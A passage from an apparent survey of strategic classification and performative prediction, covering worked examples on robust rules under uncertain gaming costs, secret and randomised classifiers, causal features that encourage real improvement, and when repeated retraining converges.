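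A small error in the assumed cost of raising a score can make a classifier much less accurate. Suppose half of applicants are qualified and score 5.1, the rest are unqualified and score 4.9, and acceptance is worth 2 to each applicant. If each extra point costs 1, a cut-off of 7 separates the two groups perfectly, because reaching it costs qualified applicants 1.9 and unqualified applicants 2.1. If each point really costs 1.1, reaching the cut-off costs qualified applicants 2.09, so they don't try and the institution rejects everyone. If each point costs 0.9, reaching it costs unqualified applicants 1.89, so the institution accepts everyone. In both cases, a 10% error in the cost raises the error rate from 0% to 50%.

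Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two different costs in the broad class they study, however similar, there is a population for which a rule that is perfect under one cost is no better than tossing a coin under the other. Such populations are contrived. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, 10% errors in the cost lead to error rates of only about 2%, because few people are close to the boundary.

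They also study a less contrived case, in which the scores of qualified and unqualified people form two bell curves of the same width. Let m be the distance from the centre of each curve to the midpoint between them, and let e be the error in predicting how far people can raise their scores, both in standard deviations. The mistake about costs adds

Φ(m) − ½[Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e)]

to the error rate, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If m = 2, the error rate is 2.3% when the institution knows the costs. It rises by about 6 percentage points if e = 1, and by about 23 if e = 2.

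Errors in estimating the cost of changing a feature matter most when the feature is easy to change. Someone willing to spend 2 can raise a feature by 20 units if each unit costs 0.1, but by only 10 if each costs 0.2. The same difference of 0.1 hardly matters for a feature that costs 5 per unit. In the Kenyan smartphone experiment, texting was one of the easiest behaviours to change, but its estimated response was imprecise, which is a problem for anyone who relies on measured costs. Such errors can also add up when there are many features.

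An institution might think it safer to assume that gaming is very easy and set a high cut-off. But the cut-off of 7 works only because qualified people can reach it, and if it is too high for them, the institution refuses people it wants. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore recommend choosing a range of plausible costs and finding the rule whose worst result within that range is as good as possible:

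minimise over θ the maximum over c in C of Risk_c(θ),

where C is the set of plausible costs and Risk_c(θ) is the model's average loss if the true cost is c. In the example with evenly spread scores, suppose a point could cost anything from 0.5 to 2.

| Cut-off | Error if a point costs 0.5 | Error if it costs 1 | Error if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (assumes a cost of 1) | 20% | 0% | 10% |
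| 9 (assumes a cost of 0.5) | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| 7.5 (best worst case) | 15% | 5% | 15% |

The cut-off of 7.5 is never the best choice at any of these three costs, but its error is never more than 15%.

For a linear score with many features, the only thing about the cost function that matters is the largest amount by which anyone would be willing to raise their score, which simplifies the calculation. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's algorithm sorts the training examples to find the most damaging value of this amount for the current rule, then adjusts the rule and repeats. They add a penalty that removes false minima, where the search could get stuck, and prove that the algorithm converges to the rule with the lowest worst-case value of a standard substitute for the error rate. The paper contains no tests on real data, and the guarantee holds only if the true cost is within the chosen range. A very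 wide range is more likely to include the true cost, but it can produce a rule that performs poorly under the most likely costs.

Levanon and Rosenfeld had already tried worst-case training on artificial data with two features, where the true cost was a quarter of their estimate. A classifier trained using the estimated cost was 74% accurate, one trained for the worst case over a wide range of costs was 91% accurate, and one trained using the true cost made almost no mistakes.

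### Publishing, hiding or randomising the rule

The game assumes that the institution publishes its rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens if the institution keeps the rule secret and applicants try to work it out. It defines the *price of opacity* as the extra prediction error from hiding a gaming-resistant rule, and gives a condition under which this price is positive, so that publishing the rule leads to lower error.

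The example with evenly spread scores shows how secrecy can backfire. The cut-off of 7 works only if qualified people know they need to reach 7. If it is secret, nobody raises their score, and the institution wrongly refuses the 20% of applicants who score between 5 and 7. A secret cut-off of 5 would make no mistakes, but if it leaked, the 20% who score between 3 and 5 would raise their scores to 5 and be wrongly admitted. Secrecy can therefore work with a rule designed for people who don't respond to it, but only while the rule stays secret. In Kenya, replacing a secret standard rule with a published robust one raised the error by about 9%.

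An institution can also reveal only part of its rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) describes work by Lee Cohen and colleagues in which applicants have beliefs about what the rule might be, and the institution chooses how much to tell them. Suppose the cut-off is 6, but the institution says only that it is either 6 or 8, and applicants think both are equally likely. Reaching 6 then gives them a half chance of getting in, which is worth 2 to them, so they will spend up to 1 to reach it. Everyone who starts above 5 ends up with at least 6 and gets in, and nobody else does, so the institution makes no mistakes. Qualified people also spend half as much in total as they would with a published cut-off of 7. But this works only while people believe that 8 is possible. Once they learn that the cut-off is always 6, everyone who starts above 4 gets in.

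A randomised rule can remove the reason to game even when people know the rule, as Braverman and Garg (2020) show in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. The institution publishes the probability of acceptance for each score and then draws lots. Suppose acceptance is worth 2, each extra point costs 1, and the probability rises steadily from 0 at a score of 4 to 1 at a score of 6. An extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most a half, which is worth no more than the point costs, so nobody gains by raising their score.

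| Rule | Who gets in | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 5, secret, nobody moves | Above 5 | 0% |
| Cut-off of 5, published or leaked | Above 3 | 20% |
| Cut-off of 7, published | Above 5 | 0% |
| Cut-off of 7, secret, nobody moves | Above 7 | 20% |
| Cut-off of 6, announced as "6 or 8" | Above 5 | 0% |
| Probability rising from 0 at 4 to 1 at 6 | Above 6, and some between 4 and 6 | 5% |

The randomised rule makes more mistakes than the published cut-off of 7, but nobody has to spend anything on gaming. Braverman and Garg judge rules by their *efficiency*, which is accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming, in units where acceptance is worth 1. The cut-off of 7 has an efficiency of 0.90 and the randomised rule 0.95. For a broad class of costs on a single feature, they prove that the most efficient randomised rule gives no one a reason to change that feature.

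Randomised rules have practical problems. The law may require an institution to treat identical applicants identically. The institution also has a reason to break its promise to randomise, because once everyone has reported their true score, it could accept those above 5 and make no mistakes. If applicants expect this, they will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that the same incentive exists whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one. When several colleges admit students from the same pool, each has little effect on how applicants behave, so it has even less reason to keep its promise.

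They suggest making the features noisier instead, for example by restricting what information colleges can see. This is easier to enforce than a college's promise to ignore information it already has. They give an example in which noise makes a fixed rule more accurate by making gaming less worthwhile. However, all their results are for a single feature.

Geary and Gouk study randomised rules with any number of features. The best randomised rule can't be less accurate than the best fixed one, since an institution can always choose one rule with probability 1. They argue that the best randomised rule is strictly more accurate if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and people can't game two equally good fixed rules in the same way. Applicants then have to guess which rule they will face. However, they assume in their proof that people's best response to a rule is also the one that causes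 the most mistakes. This isn't true of the cut-off of 7, which makes more mistakes when qualified people don't respond. Randomising may therefore help in fewer cases than the theorem implies.

### How many examples it takes

Anticipating gaming doesn't necessarily require more training data. The number of examples a type of model needs grows roughly in proportion to its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that models of that type can label in every possible way. A cut-off on a single score, for example, has a VC dimension of 1, because it can accept or refuse any one person but can't accept someone with a low score while refusing someone with a high score.

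A classifier that anticipates gaming should be judged by who it accepts after everyone has moved. For linear rules where the effort of moving equals the distance moved, gaming only shifts the boundary, so the VC dimension stays the same. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that for other types of model it can rise or fall. For most neural networks it can't fall. In extreme cases it falls from infinity to zero, which makes an unlearnable problem learnable only because all the available rules now lead to the same decisions. For example, if every rule accepts so many scattered profiles that everyone can reach one, then everyone is accepted whichever rule the institution chooses.

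How far the VC dimension can rise is an open question. Earlier work found that if each person can choose from at most k possible changes, the dimension rises by at most a factor of about log k. This bound is useless when people can change their features by any amount, since k is then infinite. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conjecture that a learnable type of model stays learnable for all costs based on distance.

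Randomising doesn't slow learning much either. Geary and Gouk prove that randomised rules approach their best possible accuracy at the same rate as ordinary classifiers do when nobody games them.

The guarantees can still be too loose to be useful. Hardt and colleagues' formula requires about 400,000 labelled examples to guarantee, with 95% probability, that their algorithm comes within 10 percentage points of the best possible accuracy, although standard results on thresholds suggest that a few thousand would be enough. All these figures assume that the institution knows the cost function, or at least a range that contains it, and that nobody had gamed the training data. An institution can learn who repays from records of past borrowers who weren't gaming, but no number of these records will show how much it would cost those borrowers to inflate a balance.

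## Separating gaming from real improvement

Records of past borrowers also can't show whether someone who raises their savings becomes more likely to repay. Training against gaming avoids this question by assuming that nobody's outcome changes. To see the harm this assumption can do, take the earlier example, in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, people above 5 are qualified, each extra point costs 1 and acceptance is worth 2. If the extra points are fake, only people who started above 5 are qualified, but if they reflect real improvement, anyone who reaches 5 becomes qualified.

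| Cut-off | Share accepted | Errors if the points are fake | Errors if the points are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| 7 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A lender that mistakes gaming for improvement sets a cut-off of 5 and makes bad loans to 20% of applicants. If it makes the opposite mistake, it sets a cut-off of 7 and makes no classification errors, but it loses the 20% of applicants who would have become good borrowers to reach a cut-off of 5.

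### Causes and correlates

Whether a change is real depends on why the feature predicts repayment. A simple diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects, might look like this:

income → repayment ← carefulness → wording of the application

Income is a *causal feature*, because an applicant who earns more can repay more easily. The wording of the application is a *non-causal feature*. It predicts repayment only because carefulness, which the lender can't observe directly, leads people both to write better applications and to keep up with their payments. An applicant who pays someone to rewrite the form changes the wording without becoming more likely to repay.

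The same data can fit different causal diagrams. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that looks at applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or people who are already better engineers may contribute more. Rewarding contributions improves people's skill only in the first case.

They measure the improvement that a classifier f causes as

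I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the true outcome. They say that f encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Because this is an average, a rule can encourage improvement even if many people game it.

A rule based only on a non-causal feature can also encourage improvement. Suppose practice raises skill one for one, skill raises a test score, and the employer looks only at the score. Let p be an applicant's extra practice and s the rise in their score, and suppose the total cost is ½(1.25p² + 1.25s² − 1.5ps). The last term means practice makes a higher score easier to get. The applicant's best choice is s = 1.25 and p = 0.75, so skill rises by 0.75 even though the score doesn't cause skill. If practice didn't make the score easier to raise, the applicant would work only on test-taking tricks.

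### Why rewarding improvement requires causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that any method that can always find a rule encouraging improvement, or correctly report that none exists, can also discover causes. Suppose a researcher knows that contributions and skill are directly linked but not which causes which. The researcher gives the method a problem in which people can change their contributions effortlessly but everything else is too hard to change directly, and asks for a rule that raises skill. If the method finds one, contributions cause skill. If it reports that none exists, skill causes contributions. Repeating this for every direct link gives the direction of each one. Ordinary records generally can't establish these directions, no matter how many records the researcher has, so the method must get causal information from another source.

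The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. This can fail, for instance if a change is as likely to hurt as to help.

Miller and colleagues note that the result doesn't mean designing good incentives is computationally hard. A lender could run an experiment, such as offering a budgeting course to randomly chosen applicants and comparing repayment. The result concerns methods that work on every problem, so a lender could also guess correctly in a particular case, but it couldn't tell from its old records that it had guessed right. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality at work doesn't raise productivity, although it sounds as if it should.

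Several earlier papers assumed cost functions under which a change is harder to make the more it raises a person's true qualification, and free if it doesn't raise it at all. Constructing such a cost function also provably requires knowing which features are causal.

### Rewarding effort through imperfect measures

Even an institution that knows the causes may be unable to reward them directly. A teacher wants students to study but sees only test and homework scores, which students can also raise by cheating on the test or copying homework. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when some grading rule can still make studying the best choice.

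In their model, a student has a fixed amount of effort to divide between actions. Measure i has the value

F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j),

where x_j is the effort spent on action j, α_ji is how much each hour of it contributes to the measure, and f_i allows for diminishing returns.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Each shortcut is the fastest way to raise one of the scores. But if the test and homework count equally towards the grade and there are no diminishing returns, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test makes up between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

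If the shortcuts add 5 points an hour, no weighting works. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same scores, and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. In general, a rule can induce studying only if

s_T / c_T + s_H / c_H ≥ 1,

where s_T and s_H are what an hour of studying adds to the test and the homework, and c_T and c_H are what an hour of the matching shortcut adds. The sum is 4/3 when the shortcuts add 3 points and 4/5 when they add 5.

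The same test works for any number of actions and measures. If some mix of other actions raises every measure as much as an hour of the desired action does, but takes less than an hour, no rule that rewards higher scores can induce the desired action. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the measures can, so the institution doesn't need a more complicated rule to induce it. Diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

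A lender can have a reason to keep features that are easy to game. Careful budgeting raises an applicant's savings balance and prevents late payments, while borrowing from relatives only raises the balance. A score that weights both features appropriately can make budgeting worthwhile even if there is a faster way to improve each one alone.

However, the lender must know how much each kind of effort adds to each feature, and Miller and colleagues point out that this is itself causal knowledge. Applicants must also find the best plan, and most people in Ebrahimi and colleagues' college-application experiment failed to do so when the weights were unequal. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to applicants who only need to pass a classifier and who may not fully understand it or the causes involved.

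The cut-off affects who makes an effort. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) studies a planner who wants to raise people's average quality but sees only some of the features that determine it. If quality is a weighted sum of features and every rise in the score is rewarded, the best rule for any population keeps the visible features' true weights and ignores the rest. With a cut-off, only people just below it respond, so different weights may do more good by bringing more people within reach of it. Finding the best weights is then much harder. The paper's algorithm guarantees only a quarter of the best possible gain, and it needs some noise in the data and a tool for finding dense clusters of people.

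### Training a classifier to encourage improvement

Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, build the distinction into training. They sort features into three kinds: immutable ones such as age, improvable ones that affect the outcome, and manipulable ones that people can change without affecting it. They then look for the linear classifier h that minimises

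P(h(x_M) ≠ y) + λ P(h(x_I) ≠ +1).

Here x_M is a person's best response if they can change only manipulable features, and x_I is their best response if they can change only improvable ones. The first term penalises errors caused by gaming. The term with λ penalises refusing people who have made their best honest effort.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on four real datasets with simulated responses, in which manipulating was easier than improving. Its "improvement rate" was 56% on credit-card data and 53% on German credit data, compared with 35% and 29% for a classifier trained to resist every change. But this rate is the share of people with bad outcomes whom the classifier would accept if they changed only improvable features. It doesn't measure whether their outcomes got better, and a classifier that accepted everyone would score 100%. The gains are more convincing because the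 method also made fewer errors after gaming than the resistant classifier on three datasets, and about as many on the fourth.

The method also assumes that the features have already been sorted correctly, and researchers disagree even about textbook examples. Chen and colleagues list education as a feature that people can improve to become more likely to repay. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, suggest that education may predict repayment only because both depend on socioeconomic status.

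### When features and outcomes shift together

A lender that cares only about accuracy still has to predict which changes are real. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, show that causal and non-causal features lead to different kinds of distribution shift. If a classifier uses only non-causal features, people's responses change both the mix of features and the link between features and outcomes. If it uses only causal features, only the mix changes. This is covariate shift, which reweighting old records can handle.

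The result for causal features holds only if these features are independent of the causes the lender can't see. If careful people also tend to earn more, part of the link between income and repayment is due to carefulness. Someone who takes a second job doesn't become more careful, so they will repay less often than the old records suggest for their new income.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's training method uses both causal and non-causal features. It first learns a model of how outcomes depend on these features from records collected before anyone responded. For each candidate classifier, it simulates people's responses and predicts their new outcomes from their *new* causal features and their *original* non-causal ones. It uses the original non-causal features because, for instance, the original wording of an application is still evidence of how careful the applicant is, while the rewritten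 wording may not be. The method then chooses the classifier that best matches the predicted outcomes. After each release, it collects new data, estimates what people's non-causal features were before they changed them, and updates the outcome model.

Tests of the method used two real datasets, simulated responses and ten rounds of retraining. On card fraud, it was 86.6% accurate, compared with 78.4% for a method that anticipated responses but assumed fixed outcomes, and 66.7% for ordinary training. It gained accuracy partly by encouraging people to move to where their outcomes would be good. A version that also encouraged people to move into regions with little data reached 87.8%. A lender using that version would push some applicants to make changes before knowing whether those changes would help.

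In an experiment on spam data, one causal feature was set to improve outcomes up to a point and worsen them beyond it. The method that assumed fixed outcomes pushed 7.2% of cases from a good outcome to a bad one. Its accuracy was 91.2% when measured against the old outcomes, but its true accuracy was 84.0%. The new method avoided this problem and was 92.4% accurate.

On the card data, the exploring version produced a net improvement in outcomes for 12% of people, but it left people worse off on average than ordinary training did. Average welfare, counting decisions and the effort of changing, was −0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.25 under ordinary training.

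The researchers chose the rule that determined outcomes in these tests and told the method which features were causal. When they gave it wrong feature types, accuracy fell slowly. Even with every type wrong, the method was about as accurate on the card data as the one that assumed fixed outcomes, and more accurate on the spam data. Accuracy fell much more when they removed the mislabelled features instead.

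### Learning when people can only improve

If every change is real, a lender doesn't have to locate the true cut-off exactly. In the table at the start of this section, every cut-off from 5 to 7 gives zero errors if the extra points are real. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) proves this more generally. If people who score at least θ are qualified and everyone can raise their score by r, any cut-off from θ to θ + r makes no errors. A finite number of examples can then be enough for perfect accuracy, whereas an ordinary classifier usually needs at least 1/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε and can't expect to reach zero.

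Attias and colleagues count it as an error when someone ends up accepted without being qualified, but not when a qualified person has to make an effort to be accepted, or when the cut-off is too high for someone who could have reached the true standard. Their results therefore favour cautious rules that refuse doubtful cases. In experiments on three real datasets and one artificial one, cautious models often started with more errors, but these fell quickly, sometimes to zero, as people became able to improve more.

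Improvement can also make learning harder. Suppose everyone who scores between 25 and 75 is qualified, except at one unknown score b in that range. People in the range can't move, and everyone outside it can move anywhere. Without movement, a lender could ignore b, because almost nobody has exactly that score. But if the lender accepts b, everyone outside the range might move there and be accepted without being qualified. The lender's data will almost certainly never include b, and Attias and colleagues prove that its expected error is at least 25% however much data it collects. The example assumes that people who can choose between several accepted scores pick the worst one for the lender.

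Conversely, if everyone can become like anyone else, the lender can learn any standard, however complicated, by finding one qualified person and accepting only people exactly like them. So a finite VC dimension, which determines whether ordinary learning is possible, is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning here. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) restates this result, and *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) extends the approach to people who respond repeatedly.

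*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) models improvement as uncertain. Let η(x) be the probability that someone with features x has a good outcome, and assume that η stays correct when people change their features. If a loan applicant who would have defaulted changes their features and raises η from 60% to 80%, they now have a (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 50% chance of repaying. The paper's algorithm estimates η from old records, simulates people's responses, and trains a linear classifier on the resulting outcomes.

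The method had the lowest error on four of five datasets. On home-equity loans, its error was 22.0%, compared with 32.5% for a method that treated every change as gaming. The latter did slightly better on adults' incomes.

Shrivastava and colleagues assume that η stays correct after people respond, which amounts to treating every feature as causal. They present it as an advantage that nobody has to sort features into causal and non-causal. For the school that counts books, the assumption would mean that when a family buys 100 books, its child becomes as promising as children in families that already had 100. The experiments can't test this assumption, because they use it to generate the outcomes after people respond.

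They also advise a lender that can't estimate η to design for pure gaming. Under the same assumption, the resulting classifier never makes more errors than one designed for people who don't respond at all. This matches the example at the start, where a cut-off of 7 is safe whether the points are fake or real.

### When applicants gain from a stricter rule

Góis and colleagues ask whether applicants can also gain when a lender starts to anticipate their responses. Suppose everyone who earns at least $40,000 repays, nobody who earns under $20,000 does, and repayment in between depends on family support that the lender can't see. If everyone in between can raise their income to $40,000, a cut-off at that level makes no errors. This remains true if applicants become willing to do more, because anyone else who reaches $40,000 will also repay. But if the rule also counts how the application is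 worded, applicants can work on the wording instead of their income, and some get loans they can't repay.

If applicants care only about getting the loan, they lose on average when the lender becomes stricter. But an applicant who defaults may lose a home. Let δ be the value of acceptance and δ₂ the later harm from being accepted and failing. If the lender cares only about accuracy, applicants gain on average when

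δ₂ > [C + δ(L + G)] / (I + G).

C is the average extra effort under the stricter rule, in dollars. L is the share of applicants who would have been good borrowers but now miss out, G is the share who would have gamed and defaulted but are now refused, and I is the share who improve instead of gaming. Suppose acceptance is worth $200, C is $12, and L, G and I are 5%, 10% and 20%. Then applicants gain on average if a default harms them by more than (12 + 0.15 × 200)/(0.10 + 0.20) = $140.

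Some good borrowers lose their loans, which the average does not show. Applicants in the model also decide how to respond without considering δ₂, so the stricter rule serves their long-term interests but not the interests they act on.

### Should a classifier use only causal features?

These results might suggest using only causal features. Góis and colleagues give a further argument for doing so when outcomes are partly random and the lender trains on data from before anyone responded. They split a classifier's loss into the parts due to missing information, transferring the model to changed data, and unavoidable randomness. A classifier that leaves out non-causal features loses information but has no transfer loss, while the transfer loss of one that uses them has no upper limit. This doesn't mean that the error rate will be high, because they measure loss with cross-entropy, which penalises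 confident mistakes without limit. The argument doesn't apply to classifiers trained to anticipate the response.

Chen and colleagues' results give an idea of how much accuracy the advice can cost. These are the error rates:

| Dataset | All features, nobody games | All features, after gaming | Without manipulable features | Constructive method, after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 29.5% | 34.7% | 29.7% | 29.4% |
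| Adult incomes | 23.1% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| German credit | 30.9% | 39.3% | 36.1% | 34.2% |
| Spam | 7.1% | 38.9% | 10.2% | 14.7% |

Dropping the features people could manipulate always worked better than ignoring the gaming, but on the adult income dataset it raised the error by more than 10 percentage points when nobody gamed. Keeping those features and planning for gaming did better on two datasets and clearly worse only on the spam dataset. This is an imperfect test of the advice, because the reduced classifier kept features that nobody can change, such as age, whether or not they were causal.

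The strongest evidence against the advice comes from data in which nobody was responding to the classifier. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on one part of each population, or *domain*, and tested them on another. In every task, models using all features were more accurate than models using only causal ones, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal models' accuracy also didn't fall by less in the new domain. Specialised causal learning methods did no better, and they report that the findings held when they allowed for mistakes in choosing the causal features.

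*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply, points out that many non-causal features had a stable link with the outcome across these domains, while several supposedly causal ones did not. On this reading, the tests lacked the conditions under which causal features should help, so they do not show that causal features fail when those conditions hold.

Strategic responses can remove that stability. The wording of an application may predict repayment equally well in two regions if applicants in both write for themselves. But once a lender publishes a rule that rewards certain phrases, applicants in both regions have a reason to copy them. Applicants target the features a model relies on, especially those that are easiest to change, whereas moving the model to a new region doesn't single out those features. A lender therefore can't use Nastl and Hardt's results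 to estimate how a model will perform after applicants learn its rule.

How much this matters depends on how much people will change in response to the classifier. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best classifier gave some weight to the non-causal feature when people could change little, and less as they could change more, until it ignored the feature. When people were willing to change more than the designer expected, the causal classifier stayed accurate, while the one that used both features lost accuracy. A lender that doesn't know how much applicants will change therefore has more reason to prefer causal features than one that has measured it.

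However, using causal features doesn't protect a lender from applicants who lie. Income affects repayment, but a forged payslip changes only the income on the form. People in the Indonesian census experiment also changed what they reported rather than what they owned. If the lender can't check incomes, reported income is as open to gaming as the wording of the application.

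## Retraining after each release

A lender that can't measure how much applicants will change can still release a model, collect data on the people who respond to it, fit a new model and release that. Björkegren and colleagues call this the "industry approach" and note that companies usually also keep the decision rule secret. The lender doesn't need a cost function or a causal diagram. But each new model causes a new response, so the lender may have to keep retraining indefinitely.

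Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version called *repeated risk minimisation*, in which each model is the best fit to the data that the last one produced:

θ_{t+1} = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_t)).

The process stops if it reaches a performatively stable model, one that is the best fit to its own data:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)).

A stable model is a *fixed point* of retraining. A lender can check for stability without knowing the distribution map by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the new model does better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to change them. Another model might still have a lower loss on the data it would produce itself.

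### Predicting an average that responds

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of predicting an average that depends on the prediction. Suppose a lender publishes the average savings it expects applicants to have, θ, in thousands of dollars. Applicants treat the figure as a target, and their actual average becomes 10 + εθ. The average of the data minimizes squared loss, so each time the lender retrains, it publishes the average that its previous figure produced.

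If ε = 0.5 and the first release is 0, the next four are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. They approach 20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The distance from 20 halves with each release.

If ε = 1.2, the releases are 0, 10, 22 and 36.4, and they keep growing. One number, −50, still equals the average it causes, but the releases move away from it.

Now suppose the lender can't publish a figure above 100. The releases climb to 100 and stay there. Publishing 100 produces an average of 130, and 100 is the closest figure the lender can publish. The model is stable, but its forecast is 30 too low. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters are bounded and the data shift by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the model, but this example shows that a stable model can be inaccurate.

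A higher forecast can also lower the outcome. In a traffic example by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a forecast of a long journey keeps drivers off the road, which shortens the journey. With ε = −0.5, the releases in the savings example would be 0, 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, settling at about 6.7. With ε = −1.2, they would be 0, 10, −2 and 12.4, and the swings would keep growing.

### When retraining converges

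Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people's response is weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. The theorem uses three constants:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, which limits how far the data move when the model changes: W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖. W is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance by which data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
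- β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When θ moves by one unit, the slope changes by at least γ. A loss with γ above zero is *strongly convex*.

For the squared loss ½(z − θ)², the slope is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1. If ε < γ/β, the theorem guarantees that there is exactly one stable model, and that after t refits

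‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

Refitting brings any two models θ and φ closer together if εβ/γ is below 1. The data that result from releasing θ and from releasing φ are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart. At the model that best fits the data from φ, the average slope of the loss on those data is zero, because the model is at the bottom of the curve. On the data from θ, the average slope at that same model can differ from zero by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. The slope changes by at least γ per unit, so the bottom of the new curve is at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ away. If φ is the stable model, refitting leaves it unchanged and moves θ closer to it.

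Even when convergence is guaranteed, it can be slow. The savings forecast gets within 0.01 of its stable value after 11 refits when ε = 0.5, but takes 88 refits when ε = 0.9, which is 22 years for a lender that refits every quarter.

Retraining may never settle if the loss is convex but not strongly convex, although such a loss is usually good enough in ordinary machine learning, where any minimum is as good as any other. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of the loss βyθ, where θ must be between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is εθ. For any fixed nonzero y, this loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is at one end. If the lender releases 1, then y is positive and the best fit is −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is 1. The releases alternate forever, however small ε is, even though 0 is stable. Without curvature, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one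 end to the other.

A lender can add curvature to the loss by penalising large parameters. In the savings example with ε = 1.2, a penalty of ¼θ² raises γ from 1 to 1.5, and the releases converge to 33.3. The actual average is then 50, so the penalty makes the forecast stable but inaccurate.

### Retraining a credit score

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a dataset of 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted. A simulated bank fitted a logistic regression to ten features. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. Each applicant changed these features to

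x′ = x − εθ,

where θ now stands for the weights on those three features. People therefore moved furthest on the features that raised their predicted risk the most, and their chance of defaulting stayed the same.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Only the smallest value tested, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues still found a stable model by retraining in the same simulator with ε = 100, about 10,000 times the guaranteed limit. The theorem covers the worst possible distribution map with a given sensitivity, and the simulated borrowers were far from that worst case.

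The modeled applicants were also easier to deal with than real borrowers may be. Everyone responded at once, and the bank saw the whole population after each release. Applicants wanted the lowest possible predicted risk, so there was no cut-off for them to cluster at. With a sharp cut-off, even a few people who never respond can leave the bank with no stable model.

### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring changes in predictions rather than parameters. People respond to the predictions they get, whatever parameters produced them. The squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction, even when the prediction comes from a neural network.

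Their sensitivity condition is

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²,

where ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between two models' predictions. χ² measures the difference between two distributions by how much the frequency of each combination of features and label changes. Let M be the steepest slope of the loss as the prediction changes, and let C limit how much rarer a release can make any type of applicant. If the set of available models is convex, so that the average of two models is also an available model, retraining converges when √(Cε)M/γ is below 1. For a real network, which may not meet this condition, the limit is half as high, and retraining only gets close to a stable model. How close depends on how well the network can approximate the best predictions.

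The drawback is that χ² is infinite if one release produces applicants of a type that another never does. This rules out perfect best response, because nobody is then left just below the cut-off, and that empty range moves whenever the lender moves the cut-off. Mofakhami and colleagues show that simply switching the condition back to the earth mover's distance would let retraining alternate between two models, however small ε is.

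The method was tested in a simulation using credit data and a small two-layer network. Rejected applicants replace their changeable features with those of a randomly chosen person. The chance of rejection is the model's prediction plus a constant δ. The theory guarantees near-convergence for δ above 0.67, and retraining converged at both 0.7 and 0.9.

This is a weak test, however. When δ is 0.9, every applicant has at least a 90% chance of rejection whatever the model predicts, so the model has little influence on who changes their features. Random replacement also differs from gaming, in which people change their features to get a favourable prediction.

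### A thousand refits

Even when retraining converges, the early releases can be very bad. Björkegren and colleagues simulated an institution that predicts the right payment for each person from three behaviours. The first behaviour was the best predictor and the easiest to change. People with high values of it were ten times as good at gaming as everyone else. The institution released a standard rule, let everyone respond, refitted the rule to all the data so far, and repeated.

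The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.27 before anyone responded. These are the errors after people responded to each release:

| Rule | Weight on the easiest behaviour | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.04 | 3,961 |
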